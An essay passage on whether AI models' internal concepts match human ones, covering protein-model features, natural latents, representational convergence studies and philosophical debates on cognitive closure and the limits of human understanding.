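Simon and Zou found one group of features that had no Swiss-Prot label, but they identified it as a detector for glycosyltransferases, a familiar family of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Other features are more specific than the labels. In kinases, another well-known enzyme family, three features respond to slightly different places around the binding site, where the database may have only one broad description.

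Catalogues of protein parts are also far from complete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a leading database listed only about 350 short functional patterns in 2025. To add one, biologists have to find regions of different proteins that do the same job and line up their sequences, which takes a lot of laboratory work.

Some unlabelled features may not correspond to any biological function. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mainly store patterns of evolution, such as positions that tend to change together, and learn little of the physics that makes a protein fold. A feature might therefore detect that two proteins share an ancestor. That would help the model predict hidden letters, but it might be no help to a biologist trying to work out what the proteins do.

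Other work gets closer to a discovery by asking a narrower question. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines how a model predicts the temperatures that nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, can withstand. Some of the model's features picked out parts of the molecule already known to stabilise it, while others pointed to amino acids that nobody had yet characterised as stabilising. These amino acids are still candidates, and experts had to work out by hand what each feature might mean. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, likewise present features as a source of hypotheses about biological mechanisms.

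There seems to be no published count of how many unlabelled features were later found to correspond to real biology. A fair count would need a random sample, because researchers tend to follow up the features that look most promising. They could pick 100 unlabelled features at random, change the amino acids where each is most active, and make similar changes elsewhere in the same proteins as a comparison. If the changes at the active sites altered the protein's function much more often, the features would be tracking something that matters, though biologists would still have to work out what it was.

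Until someone does this, the missing labels are better evidence of gaps in the databases than of limits to human thought. The glycosyltransferase features aren't beyond people in any sense. If experiments confirm one of the nanobody candidates, it will count only as "unknown so far", because biologists already have the concept of an amino acid that stabilises a protein. A feature would count as "not yet conceived" if it picked out places in many unrelated proteins that shared some useful property nobody had thought to define. Some of the thousands of unlabelled features may do that, but a missing label isn't enough to identify them.

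## Whether machine concepts converge with human ones

Biologists could name some of the features inside the protein model, but not most of them. How many of the others match human concepts depends partly on where concepts come from. If concepts depend mainly on the world, any capable learner should end up with roughly the same ones. If they depend mainly on the learner, machines may have many that people lack.

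People discussing this subject often treat three claims as one: that machines agree with each other, that machines agree with people, and that machines have no concepts beyond those people have. Each can be true without the next. Two fruit-sorting machines might both group fruit by how much ethylene it gives off, which no shopper does. A machine could also share all of a shopper's concepts and have a chemist's concepts that the shopper lacks.

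### Information that separate parts share

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has made the best-developed theoretical case for convergence. In slides for a talk, he describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. For example, predicting when a sled will reach the bottom of a hill requires knowing its speed and position but not the arrangement of its molecules.

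*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides his hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away from it. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that many kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries. If all three are right, machines should largely share concepts with each other and with people, but that wouldn't mean people have already found every useful summary.

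*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical version. A latent is a variable that a mind doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. It is a natural latent over two observed parts of the world if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that anyone who knows the latent can learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. The second, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

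Suppose a loaded die has a 30 per cent chance of landing on six, and someone rolls it 1,000 times. Either half of the record would typically give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true figure, so redundancy holds approximately. Someone who already knew the die's exact bias would learn nothing about the last 500 rolls from the first 500, so mediation holds too. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent over the two halves, but not over two single rolls, because a single roll reveals very little about it.

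Wentworth and Lorell prove that natural latents can be translated between minds. Suppose Alice has a concept that is a natural latent over two parts of the world. Bob uses different concepts, but they give the same predictions about those parts and fully explain the connection between them. Alice's concept contains only information that appears in both parts, and Bob's concepts must include all the information the parts share. Anyone who knew the values of Bob's concepts could therefore work out the value of Alice's.

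No other kind of concept has this guarantee. Bob might use a complete record of the first part as his latent, since that trivially explains whatever the two parts have in common, or he might use a complete record of the second. Alice's concept therefore has to be recoverable from either record alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately when there are small errors. In one worked example, Carol starts with no idea of a coin's bias. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it 1,000 more times. Someone who saw only the second batch would have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. (Two equally likely options would leave 1 bit.) The theorem allows twice this error, so someone who knew the coin's exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

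Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect efficient learners to keep natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are connected, so it suits a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that can be read off any one part, which helps a learner cope with missing or faulty inputs. These intuitions don't prove that training a network will produce such concepts.

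Natural latents also don't always exist. The heights of two sisters are related through their genes and upbringing, but you can't work out those causes from either height alone. To explain the relation, a mind has to use some other kind of latent, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that another mind's concepts will contain it.

### Measuring agreement by nearest neighbours

Experiments can test whether networks become more alike. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. It is named after Plato because it treats pictures and sentences as partial views of one underlying reality. Part of their explanation is that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will suit all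 of them.

Researchers can't simply compare two networks' numbers, because the third number in one may have nothing to do with the third number in the other. They can compare which items each network treats as similar. Suppose each of two networks describes five items with a single number:

| Item | Text network | Nearest neighbour | Image network | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 1 | Lime | 4 | Lime |
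| Lime | 2 | Lemon | 3 | Lemon |
| Avocado | 4 | Lime | 1 | Lime |
| Tennis ball | 9 | Tennis racket | 6 | Lemon |
| Tennis racket | 11 | Tennis ball | 15 | Tennis ball |

The text network places the tennis ball closest to the racket, perhaps because people mention them together. The image network places it closest to the lemon, which is also small, round and yellow. The networks agree about the other four items, so they score 4/5, or 0.8. With more neighbours per item, the score is

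average over all items of (number of neighbours shared) / *k*

where *k* is the number of neighbours considered for each item. Two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *n* is the number of items. In the example this is 0.25. The studies described below used ten neighbours and 1,024 items, which makes it slightly less than 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that scores comparing only neighbours rose with the networks' capability. Some measures that compare the whole pattern of distances or correlations also rose.

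### How size inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of that rise came from the size of the networks. Larger networks usually describe each item with more numbers. Chance resemblances then build up more, so measures of the whole pattern give high scores even to unrelated networks. The effect grows roughly with the ratio of numbers per item to total items. It hardly affects the nearest-neighbour score, whose chance level doesn't depend on how many numbers a network uses.

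Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two networks of 12 layers give 144 comparisons, while two of 48 layers give 2,304. By chance alone, the best of 2,304 scores will usually be higher than the best of 144.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each picture went with the wrong caption, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they had a threshold that unrelated networks would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

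(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, an observed score of 0.44 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. Linear CKA, a standard measure of the whole pattern, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks that matched in every distance would also match in their neighbours.

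A correlation of 0.45 is still compatible with some convergence in the whole pattern. The study also can't show whether the trend has continued, because it used language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are several years old and much weaker than current models.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while the measures of the whole pattern are global and depend on them. Either difference could explain why only the nearest-neighbour trend survived.

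To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length. When each item has only one number, the tree joins the items in numerical order. In the example, the text network's tree runs lemon, lime, avocado, tennis ball, racket, and the image network's runs avocado, lime, lemon, tennis ball, racket. Three of the four links are the same, so the score is 0.75.

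Each of the same 204 pairs scored above chance on both measures, and both scores generally rose with capability. You and colleagues then made the measures stricter by giving less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. A link that was 10 per cent longer in one network than in the other counted for 0.91 of a full match at the mildest setting, 0.39 at the next and almost nothing at the third. The average local score fell to 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value at these three settings, and the global score fell slightly further than the local score at each.

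Stricter scoring was bound to lower the averages, as You and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, the rise in scores as networks became more capable also flattened. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those things are.

This evidence for global convergence is less independent of the nearest-neighbour evidence than it seems. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of any tree. This helps explain why the two scores correlated at 0.97 across the pairs. In the fruit and tennis example, the text network's tree has only one link that doesn't join nearest neighbours, between the avocado and the tennis ball, and the image network's tree lacks it. A better test would count only the links that don't join nearest neighbours.

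Machines' concepts can also converge for reasons that have little to do with the world. These networks learned from photographs and sentences that people produced, so they may be converging on what people notice. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that took input from different vision models and learned to predict what would happen next in simulated environments, such as a maze or a rope. As training went on, the networks whose vision models were transformers, the design behind most language models, generally became more alike.

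The network whose vision model was a ResNet, an older design, did not converge with the others. Low capability might explain this on some tasks, where it performed much worse, but not in the maze, where it succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based networks. The design of a learner therefore seems to affect its representations even when performance is similar. But this is only one ResNet, and the vision models had learned from human pictures.

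### Comparisons with people

Agreement among machines would be weak evidence that they share human concepts if all the machines differed from people in the same way. The language models that Shani and colleagues studied grouped everyday objects much as people do, but only weakly matched human judgments of how typical an object is of its category. AlphaZero learned chess without human games and still developed human chess concepts. This is some of the best evidence that a shared world can produce shared concepts, although the shared world here is only a board with fixed rules.

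*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with human brains using fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In most of them, researchers gave people and a language model the same material, often a story, and tested how well a simple formula could predict the people's brain activity from the model's internal numbers. Several studies found that larger models gave better predictions, and the review concludes that brains and models may share abstract structure.

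Model size is also a problem here. In one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design. After they adjusted for how many internal numbers each model had, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. But other studies found similarities that word-level information and skill at predicting the next word couldn't explain, so size alone doesn't explain the match.

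Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter, matched brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further training improved the models' predictions of text but not their match with the brain. The models may have learned things in later training that human brains don't represent, or fMRI may be too coarse to detect any further agreement.

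### Tasks, senses and unfamiliar theories

Differences between human groups give some reason to expect machine concepts to diverge from human ones. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia keep track of a voyage by picturing a third island off to one side and following how its direction changes against the stars. The island sometimes doesn't exist, though some Western anthropologists thought it was a refuge for emergencies. The navigators also had great difficulty with Western maps. Micronesian and Western navigators had human brains and sailed on the same kind of sea, but they had learned to navigate with different tools.

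Differences in senses can also make machine concepts differ from human ones. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors describes concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as brightness, pitch and weight. On his account, much of learning a concept is learning a new dimension. Children under about five tend to confuse the volume of a drink with its height in the glass, and once they can tell the two apart, they can sort glasses in new ways. A machine with a sense that people lack could likewise have dimensions they lack, so two things that look identical to a person might be far apart in the machine's space.

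A new dimension can also raise questions that an old concept never settled. American law traditionally held that landowners controlled the space above their land to any height. Once aeroplanes existed, this would have let any landowner forbid flights overhead, so lawmakers limited how high ownership extended. They chose the limit by weighing what people wanted from land against what they wanted from travel, so a mind with other aims might have set it elsewhere.

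A defender of natural abstractions can reply that tasks and senses influence which concepts a mind picks up but not which ones are available. On this view, visitors who cared nothing for the Earth's surface might have no concept of a tree, but they wouldn't have one that was almost, but not quite, "tree". This is plausible when things fall into well-separated groups, but less so when they vary smoothly. For example, if a program redraws a photograph of a dog with only 100 colours, the best set of colours changes slightly with the angle of the photograph and with how the program measures errors. But such small differences would rarely prevent two minds from understanding each other, so they only weakly support the idea of an alien concept.

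The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, by Del Rivo, gives three reasons why an advanced AI might think in unfamiliar terms. There may be many ways to divide up the world, and the human way may reflect human needs. Some concepts may be more useful than any that people have. Or the world's true structure may be very unlike the human picture of it, so that a mind would move away from human concepts as its understanding improved.

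Del Rivo expects these pressures to affect different kinds of concept differently. A machine that reliably picks out things people perceive, such as dogs and chairs, probably has no better method than to use the features people use. Theoretical concepts are much more likely to become alien. People have replaced ancient Greek physics, but they still count much the same animals as dogs. Del Rivo also expects machines to invent specialised concepts for activities that people have never taken up, just as people needed the concept of a pawn only once chess existed.

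Unfamiliar concepts may take a long time to develop and a lot of effort to use. Nobody would calculate a cannonball's path with quantum mechanics if classical mechanics would do. But a better concept can also make a hard problem easy, and Del Rivo thinks the effort would matter less for a more advanced machine.

The essay reports no experiments, but its division between everyday and theoretical concepts fits the evidence. Most comparisons that found agreement used everyday objects, captioned pictures or ordinary stories. They seldom tested theoretical concepts, where Del Rivo most expects divergence.

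New theories also tend to preserve what worked in old ones. General relativity gives almost the same answers as Newton's theory of gravity when gravity is weak and speeds are low. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could make their concepts likely to survive a change of theory by working with natural latents. A machine whose theory of physics is alien to us might therefore still use the concepts of mass and temperature.

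### Room for extra concepts

Two minds can agree completely on the concepts they share while one has many more. In the example with five items, suppose the text network gains a second number for each item that records how much ethylene it gives off, on a scale from 0 to 0.1. This change is too small to affect which items are nearest neighbours, so the enlarged network scores a perfect 1 against its earlier version and still scores 0.8 against the image network. But it can now identify which fruit will make the others ripen faster, which neither the earlier text network nor the image network can do.

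The brain studies also can't show whether a model has concepts that humans lack. They test whether a model's features can predict brain activity, and a model can do this equally well if it also has thousands of features that correspond to nothing in the brain. To look for extra concepts, researchers would have to reverse the test and see which of the model's features they could not predict from brain activity. Even then, a failure to predict a feature might only mean that the scanner had missed the corresponding brain activity.

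Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also allows for machine-only concepts. It guarantees that Alice's natural latent can be worked out from Bob's concepts, but Bob may have any number of others. It also applies only where both minds make the same predictions. For example, a citrus grower thinks the warmth of a kerosene stove turns lemons yellow, while a chemist knows the cause is ethylene from the stove. They make the same predictions about rooms with kerosene stoves, but different ones about rooms with electric heaters. If the observations include both kinds of room, the theorem no longer guarantees that the chemist's concepts can be worked out from the grower's.

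If a machine-only concept improved predictions, people would be in the grower's position. The machine would predict something that people did not, so the guarantee would fail for exactly the observations that made the concept useful.

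## Whether anything is beyond human understanding in principle

A citrus grower who thinks the warmth of a stove colors the fruit can learn about ethylene in a chemistry course. But humans might be unable to learn some concepts, however long or well they were taught. Philosophers were arguing about this long before anyone could look inside a neural network, and they usually imagined God, Martians or cleverer people as the minds that would understand what humans could not.

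### Arguments from the structure of the mind

Many arguments for a limit on human understanding start from other animals. Rats learn mazes well, but they can't learn one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who uses this example, thinks people must have similar limits, because the human mind also belongs to a biological organism and has a particular structure. He separates "problems", which people could solve even if they haven't yet, from "mysteries", which they never could. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), Chomsky attributes scientific discovery to a "science forming faculty", a set of mental capacities that restricts which theories people can reach. He thinks the mind's structure gives people their abilities as well as their limits, so a mind without limits would have no structure and would achieve nothing.

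The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) without relying on biology. He argued that any finite mind has built-in structure that determines which representations it can form, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor called this condition epistemic boundedness and dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent. If he was right, a superintelligence would have such limits too. Its limits might differ from ours, in which case people and the machine could each have thoughts that the other could never have.

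The psychologist Steven Pinker also argues from evolution that some things may be beyond human understanding. Natural selection tends to produce no more ability than reproduction requires, and our ancestors could have children without understanding the whole universe. Others draw the opposite conclusion, since our ancestors' survival depended on understanding the world around them. Neither inference is strong, because the original use of an ability is a poor guide to how far it reaches. People can learn calculus, for example, although our ancestors didn't need it to survive.

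Thomas Nagel offered a better analogy than the rat in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) summarizes. Some people permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old and can't grasp certain truths that other adults can. We can imagine people whose minds surpass ours by as much as ours surpass theirs, and who might understand things we never could. The comparison with apes left open whether language was the only threshold that mattered, but a nine-year-old can talk, count and ask questions. Nagel's analogy therefore suggests that there can be further limits above that threshold.

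These arguments make a limit plausible, but they don't identify anything beyond it. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite*, the astronomer Martin Rees suggests that people may be unaware of concepts crucial to physics, just as monkeys are unaware of Darwinism. Monkeys aren't puzzled by the origin of species, and people may likewise have no way to notice what lies beyond their own understanding.

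### McGinn's argument about consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn proposed that problem as a specific case of something beyond human understanding, and introduced the term "cognitive closure". A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it.

He illustrates this with a mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds did, with each idea copied from something it has perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, so it might see ice melt and wonder why, but it could not find the explanation. A mind can therefore recognise a problem that it is incapable of solving.

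McGinn thinks people are unable, even in principle, to understand how the brain produces conscious experience. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, *P*, explains it, but argues that people can't discover *P* through either introspection or the study of the brain.

People trying to explain how the brain produces experience might start with introspection. It gives them direct awareness of their experiences, but it doesn't reveal how those experiences depend on the brain, and the philosopher Colin McGinn sees no reason to think that more careful introspection would. It also supplies concepts only for the kinds of experience a person has. Someone blind from birth can't grasp what seeing red is like, and nobody knows what echolocation is like for a bat. A general theory of how brains produce experience would have to cover bats, so understanding it would require concepts that people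 can't form.

They might instead start with the brain. People perceive it as an object in space, with a shape, a colour and moving parts, and nothing of that kind seems to explain consciousness. People do form concepts of things they can't perceive, but McGinn thinks they do so by extending what they can perceive, as when they picture a molecule as a very small object. If scientists add concepts only to explain what they observe in the brain, they will add more physical properties of the same sort and never arrive at *P*.

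This kind of closure has nothing to do with complexity. The experience of red is simple enough to fit easily in a blind person's working memory. McGinn therefore says that even descendants with much larger frontal lobes and far greater general intelligence wouldn't solve the problem if they still formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, Fodor's review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, summarises the claim: people are either not smart enough or "smart in the wrong way". Fodor adds that these might be the same thing, but for McGinn they are clearly different.

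McGinn also distinguishes absolute closure, where no possible mind could solve the problem, from relative closure, where only some minds could. Only relative closure would let a superintelligence understand something that people can't. He leaves open which kind applies to consciousness, but suggests that a mind able to solve the problem might think about brains and experiences as people think about numbers, without depending on perception or introspection.

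This suggestion points to a gap in his argument. McGinn accepts that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection, and physicists have used them to describe a quantum world very unlike anything they can see. He doesn't show that scientists could never do the same for consciousness. He also treats evidence from introspection and evidence from the brain as separate starting points, but researchers can record both and look for a theory of how they vary together. Perhaps no such theory would explain why there is any experience at all, but showing that would take a further argument.

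### Davidson on truths that nobody could translate

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", Donald Davidson questioned whether a wholly foreign way of thinking is a coherent idea. For another group to organise the world by entirely different concepts, its beliefs would have to be largely true but impossible to translate into our language. If they were largely false, the group would just be mistaken.

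Davidson denied that we can make sense of this combination. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, whose account of truth connects each sentence with a statement of what would make it true. For example:

"Schnee ist weiß" is true in German if and only if snow is white.

The second half of this statement translates the German sentence. If we couldn't translate a sentence, we couldn't complete the statement, so we couldn't say what it would take for the sentence to be true. Davidson concluded that we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation. If so, the idea of a language full of truths that we could never translate is empty.

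One of Nagel's nine-year-olds could use Davidson's argument to conclude, falsely, that nine-year-olds can express every truth. It is hard to see why the argument would work any better for us. Edward finds Nagel unconvincing because Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our concepts but never discusses the appeal to Tarski. That is a fair complaint about the debate with Davidson, but a counterexample can show that an argument fails even if no one has found the faulty step.

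Edward has another response, which works even if Davidson is right about translation. Imagine a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign when the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. Adults explain this and show it on the board, but the child can't follow, and tests suggest that the child will only ever follow much simpler cases. The child already has every concept used in the explanation, such as "king" and "move". A superintelligence might similarly state a truth in ordinary English that no human could understand.

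The kind of failure matters, though. If the losing player has 30 legal replies each time, a forced mate in four has to work against 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, sequences of replies. (Real cases usually have far fewer.) The child could check them one at a time, which would take 450 hours at a minute each. The child would then know that the mate was unavoidable but might still not see why. The main difficulty with the universality thesis is whether that counts as understanding.

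### A person with unlimited paper

The physicist David Deutsch defends the universality thesis in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). One can set out the part of the case that rests on computation in five steps:

1. A machine can carry out any computation by following a finite table of very simple rules, such as "if you read a 1, write a 0 and move one square to the left".
2. A person with a pencil can follow such rules too. One particular table, that of a universal machine, is enough to imitate every other machine from a written description. With enough time and paper, a person can therefore carry out any computation.
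3. A universal computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as we like, including a brain. Whatever a mind does when it thinks is therefore a computation.
4. It follows that a person could carry out everything that any other mind does when it understands something.
5. Nothing that any mind understands is therefore closed to people.

Some philosophers and physicists reject the third step for human minds, but it is hard to reject for a superintelligence that runs on digital computers, because everything such a system does is computation.

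The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. He carries out the whole procedure and writes sensible answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word of them.

A standard reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the man, the rulebook and his notes. That may be right, but it doesn't help the universality thesis. If the system's understanding counts as human because the system includes a person, then so does a superintelligence's understanding when a person switches the machine on and reads the screen. The thesis would then be true, but it wouldn't settle whether anybody could grasp what the machine had grasped.

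The five steps would also show that Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds could understand everything, including general relativity. A nine-year-old can read a symbol, find the right row in a table and copy out a different symbol, which is all the argument requires if carrying out a computation is enough for understanding. A defender could accept this and say that the nine-year-olds are just very slow. But then "understandable in principle" would include cases that everyone would ordinarily call an inability to understand.

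Without relying on the clerk with the pencil, Deutsch describes people as "universal explainers", who can create any explanation by guessing and criticising, while computers make up for whatever speed or memory people lack. He also argues that the world can't be divided into an explicable part and an inexplicable part, because events in the inexplicable part would affect events in the other and make them inexplicable too. But an explanation can succeed without covering every underlying level. Chemists explained many reactions before anyone had the quantum mechanics that underlies them. As with the sled and its molecules, a short summary of the inexplicable part may capture everything about it that matters to the rest of the world.

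### The cost of following a thought by hand

Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ operations in a second, a common rough estimate for a human brain. A person who did one operation a second would need 10¹⁵ seconds to repeat that second of thought. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the work would take

10¹⁵ / (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 32 million years.

Someone who worked without sleep for 80 years would complete about two and a half millionths of a second of the computation. Writing out the full second, with one operation per line and 50 lines per sheet, would produce a stack of paper that reached about five times the distance to the Moon. The world's eight billion people could finish in about 35 hours if they divided the work perfectly, but each would have done 125,000 meaningless sums.

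A thought that people could follow only in this way would be "unlearnable in practice". The thesis could still be true, because it is about what is possible in principle, but it offers very little reassurance to anyone who hopes to keep up with such a machine.

But understanding a thought rarely requires repeating all the operations behind it. A mechanic understands an engine without following its molecules, and the student networks learned AlphaZero's concepts without repeating all of its training. The 32 million years is how long it would take to follow a thought that has no shorter explanation. Whether a shorter explanation exists depends on the thought, and can't be inferred from the universality thesis.

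### Whether quality is only speed

Bostrom's readers asked whether quality superintelligence reduces to speed. The better reply was that finding a procedure is different from carrying it out, and a search problem shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose an engineer is looking for one working design among 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. One mind has a concept that lets it rule out half of the remaining designs at each step, so it finishes in 100 steps. Another mind lacks the concept and tests the designs one by one. It needs about 6 × 10²⁹ tests on average, which would take around 20,000 years even at a billion billion tests a second.

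The first mind needs fewer steps because it has a concept that the second mind lacks. Someone who learned the concept could also finish in 100 steps, even working by hand, so it isn't useful to treat quality as speed. But superior quality doesn't imply closure, because the slower mind may be able to learn whatever makes the other one better.

A related objection is that "superintelligence" describes better equipment, not a new kind of thought. The advantages usually listed for a machine are resources, such as higher speed, more memory and the ability to pool what its copies learn. On this view, they would let it do more of the kind of thinking people already do.

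This may be right about the process of thinking, but the resulting thoughts could still be unfamiliar. As in the description-length example, the same operations applied to more experience can produce concepts that a less well-equipped mind never forms.

Some people who make the equipment charge go further and argue that if a machine could never explain its output to people, the output would be noise, just as a proof that no mathematician could follow would not be much of a proof. But people can often check that something works without knowing why. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. Some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves, and they work even though grandmasters can't make sense of many of the moves.

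These endgames are not good evidence for closure, though. The programs found the moves through exhaustive calculation, and many of them may have no explanation shorter than the calculation itself. In that case, people aren't missing anything that a superintelligence could understand.

### Where universality would have to begin

Critics in online debates about the thesis also ask which people are universal. Can someone with an IQ of 70 understand anything that any mind can? If not, can someone with an IQ of 80 or 90? A defender who names a score has to explain why someone ten points below it could never understand some truths, while someone ten points above it would only understand things faster. If the defender says instead that there is no sharp line, they seem to allow that universality comes in degrees, in which case a machine might have more of it than the cleverest human.

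The defender can reply that sharp lines of this kind exist among machines. An adding machine can only add, but a universal computer, which may need only a few more kinds of instruction, can run any program. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like the adding machine and people like the universal computer. Deutsch gives the example of number systems. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number.

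The reply leaves out that a system can be universal for one range of things and still not reach another, as the number example also illustrates. A notation that can write every whole number can't write one third until someone adds fractions or decimals, and the square root of minus one needs a further extension. Someone who had only ever thought about whole numbers would consider the first notation complete. Turing's work gives good reason to think that there is a limit to what can be computed and that people with paper can already reach it. Nobody has a comparable result for explanation, or even a definition precise enough to prove one.

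### What tools and other people add

Boudry and colleagues think that both the analogy with animals and the appeal to evolution overlook how people come to know things. Chomsky and McGinn seem to be thinking of a single, unaided brain. Such a brain can't detect ultraviolet light or predict the climate, but people have film, spectroscopes and computer models, and they work together. The scientific community understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single scientist does.

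Boudry and colleagues illustrate the danger of underrating these extensions by imagining alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that humans had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds and would never understand curved space-time or wave functions. The report would have been wrong, even though human brains have changed little since then.

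Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn conflates having a true theory of something with having an intuitive grasp of that theory. Boudry and colleagues later illustrated the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture a tesseract as they can picture a cube, but anyone can work out how many corners and edges it has. Sliding a square out of its plane makes a cube, which has twice as many corners, or 8. The cube has two copies of the square's 4 edges, plus a new edge traced by each of the square's 4 corners, which gives 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 edges. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract, which has 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

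Quantum mechanics is a harder case. When a particle can reach a detector by two routes, physicists give each route an "amplitude", add the amplitudes and square the size of the result to get a probability. If the amplitudes are 0.5 and −0.5, either route alone would give a probability of 0.25, but with both routes open the probability is zero. Physicists can calculate this very accurately, yet most people still find it baffling that opening a second route can stop the particle from arriving. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that people could one day have a correct theory of consciousness that nobody found intuitive. If so, McGinn's bewilderment is not evidence that such a theory is out of reach.

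This criticism fits McGinn's 1993 book, from which Vlerick and Boudry take most of their quotations, better than it fits his 1989 article. The article does give reasons why people couldn't form the necessary concept. McGinn also asks there what would happen if God gave us *P*, and he thinks the mystery would disappear. So in the article he believes that people could grasp the answer if they had it but have no way to get it, which is nearly the reverse of the position Vlerick and Boudry attack. However, their examples from physics do count against his claim that new concepts must resemble what people observe.

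Intuitive grasp can also improve. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space. According to Boudry and colleagues, experts in quantum mechanics learn to sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. They develop this sense partly through chains of metaphor. Newton explained a planet's orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used the orbits of planets as a picture of the atom. Both pictures were partly wrong, but they gave students something to build on and correct. For these reasons, Boudry and colleagues expect that if science does reach a limit, progress will slow as each step takes more effort than the last, rather than stop suddenly.

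Boudry and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls a mystery permanent must show that no possible combination of tools, including those not yet invented, could bring people any closer to a solution. This is a good answer to McGinn's confidence, since he would need to know a great deal about consciousness to be sure that nobody could explain it. It is less effective against the more modest claim that some things may be beyond our understanding. The history of science records only the concepts that people managed to form, so we can't learn from it how many others they have missed. Boudry and colleagues accept that people may never fully represent or understand some parts of reality.

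The argument from tools also makes it harder to say who "we" are. Nagel counted as one of us only someone whose mental faculties were not dramatically better or worse than his own, so a person whose brain had been rebuilt to understand more would no longer qualify. Boudry et al. count notebooks, computers and colleagues as extensions of the human mind. People who use a telescope or a textbook clearly still do the understanding themselves. But if a machine forms the concepts, draws the conclusions and reports the results, people have gained a source of true statements, much like the child who accepts that checkmate was unavoidable. The dispute about closure is partly about whether that counts as human understanding.

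### Limits on every possible mind

Some mathematical limits apply to any mind whose thinking is a form of computation. The best known is the halting problem, which Turing's work showed to be unsolvable in 1936. Suppose a program, *H*, could correctly report whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. We could then write another program, *D*, which takes the text of a program and uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. *D* runs for ever if *H* reports that the program would stop, and stops otherwise.

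When *D* runs on its own text, it runs for ever if *H* reports that it will stop, and stops if *H* reports that it will run for ever. *H* is wrong either way, so no such program can exist, however intelligent its designer.

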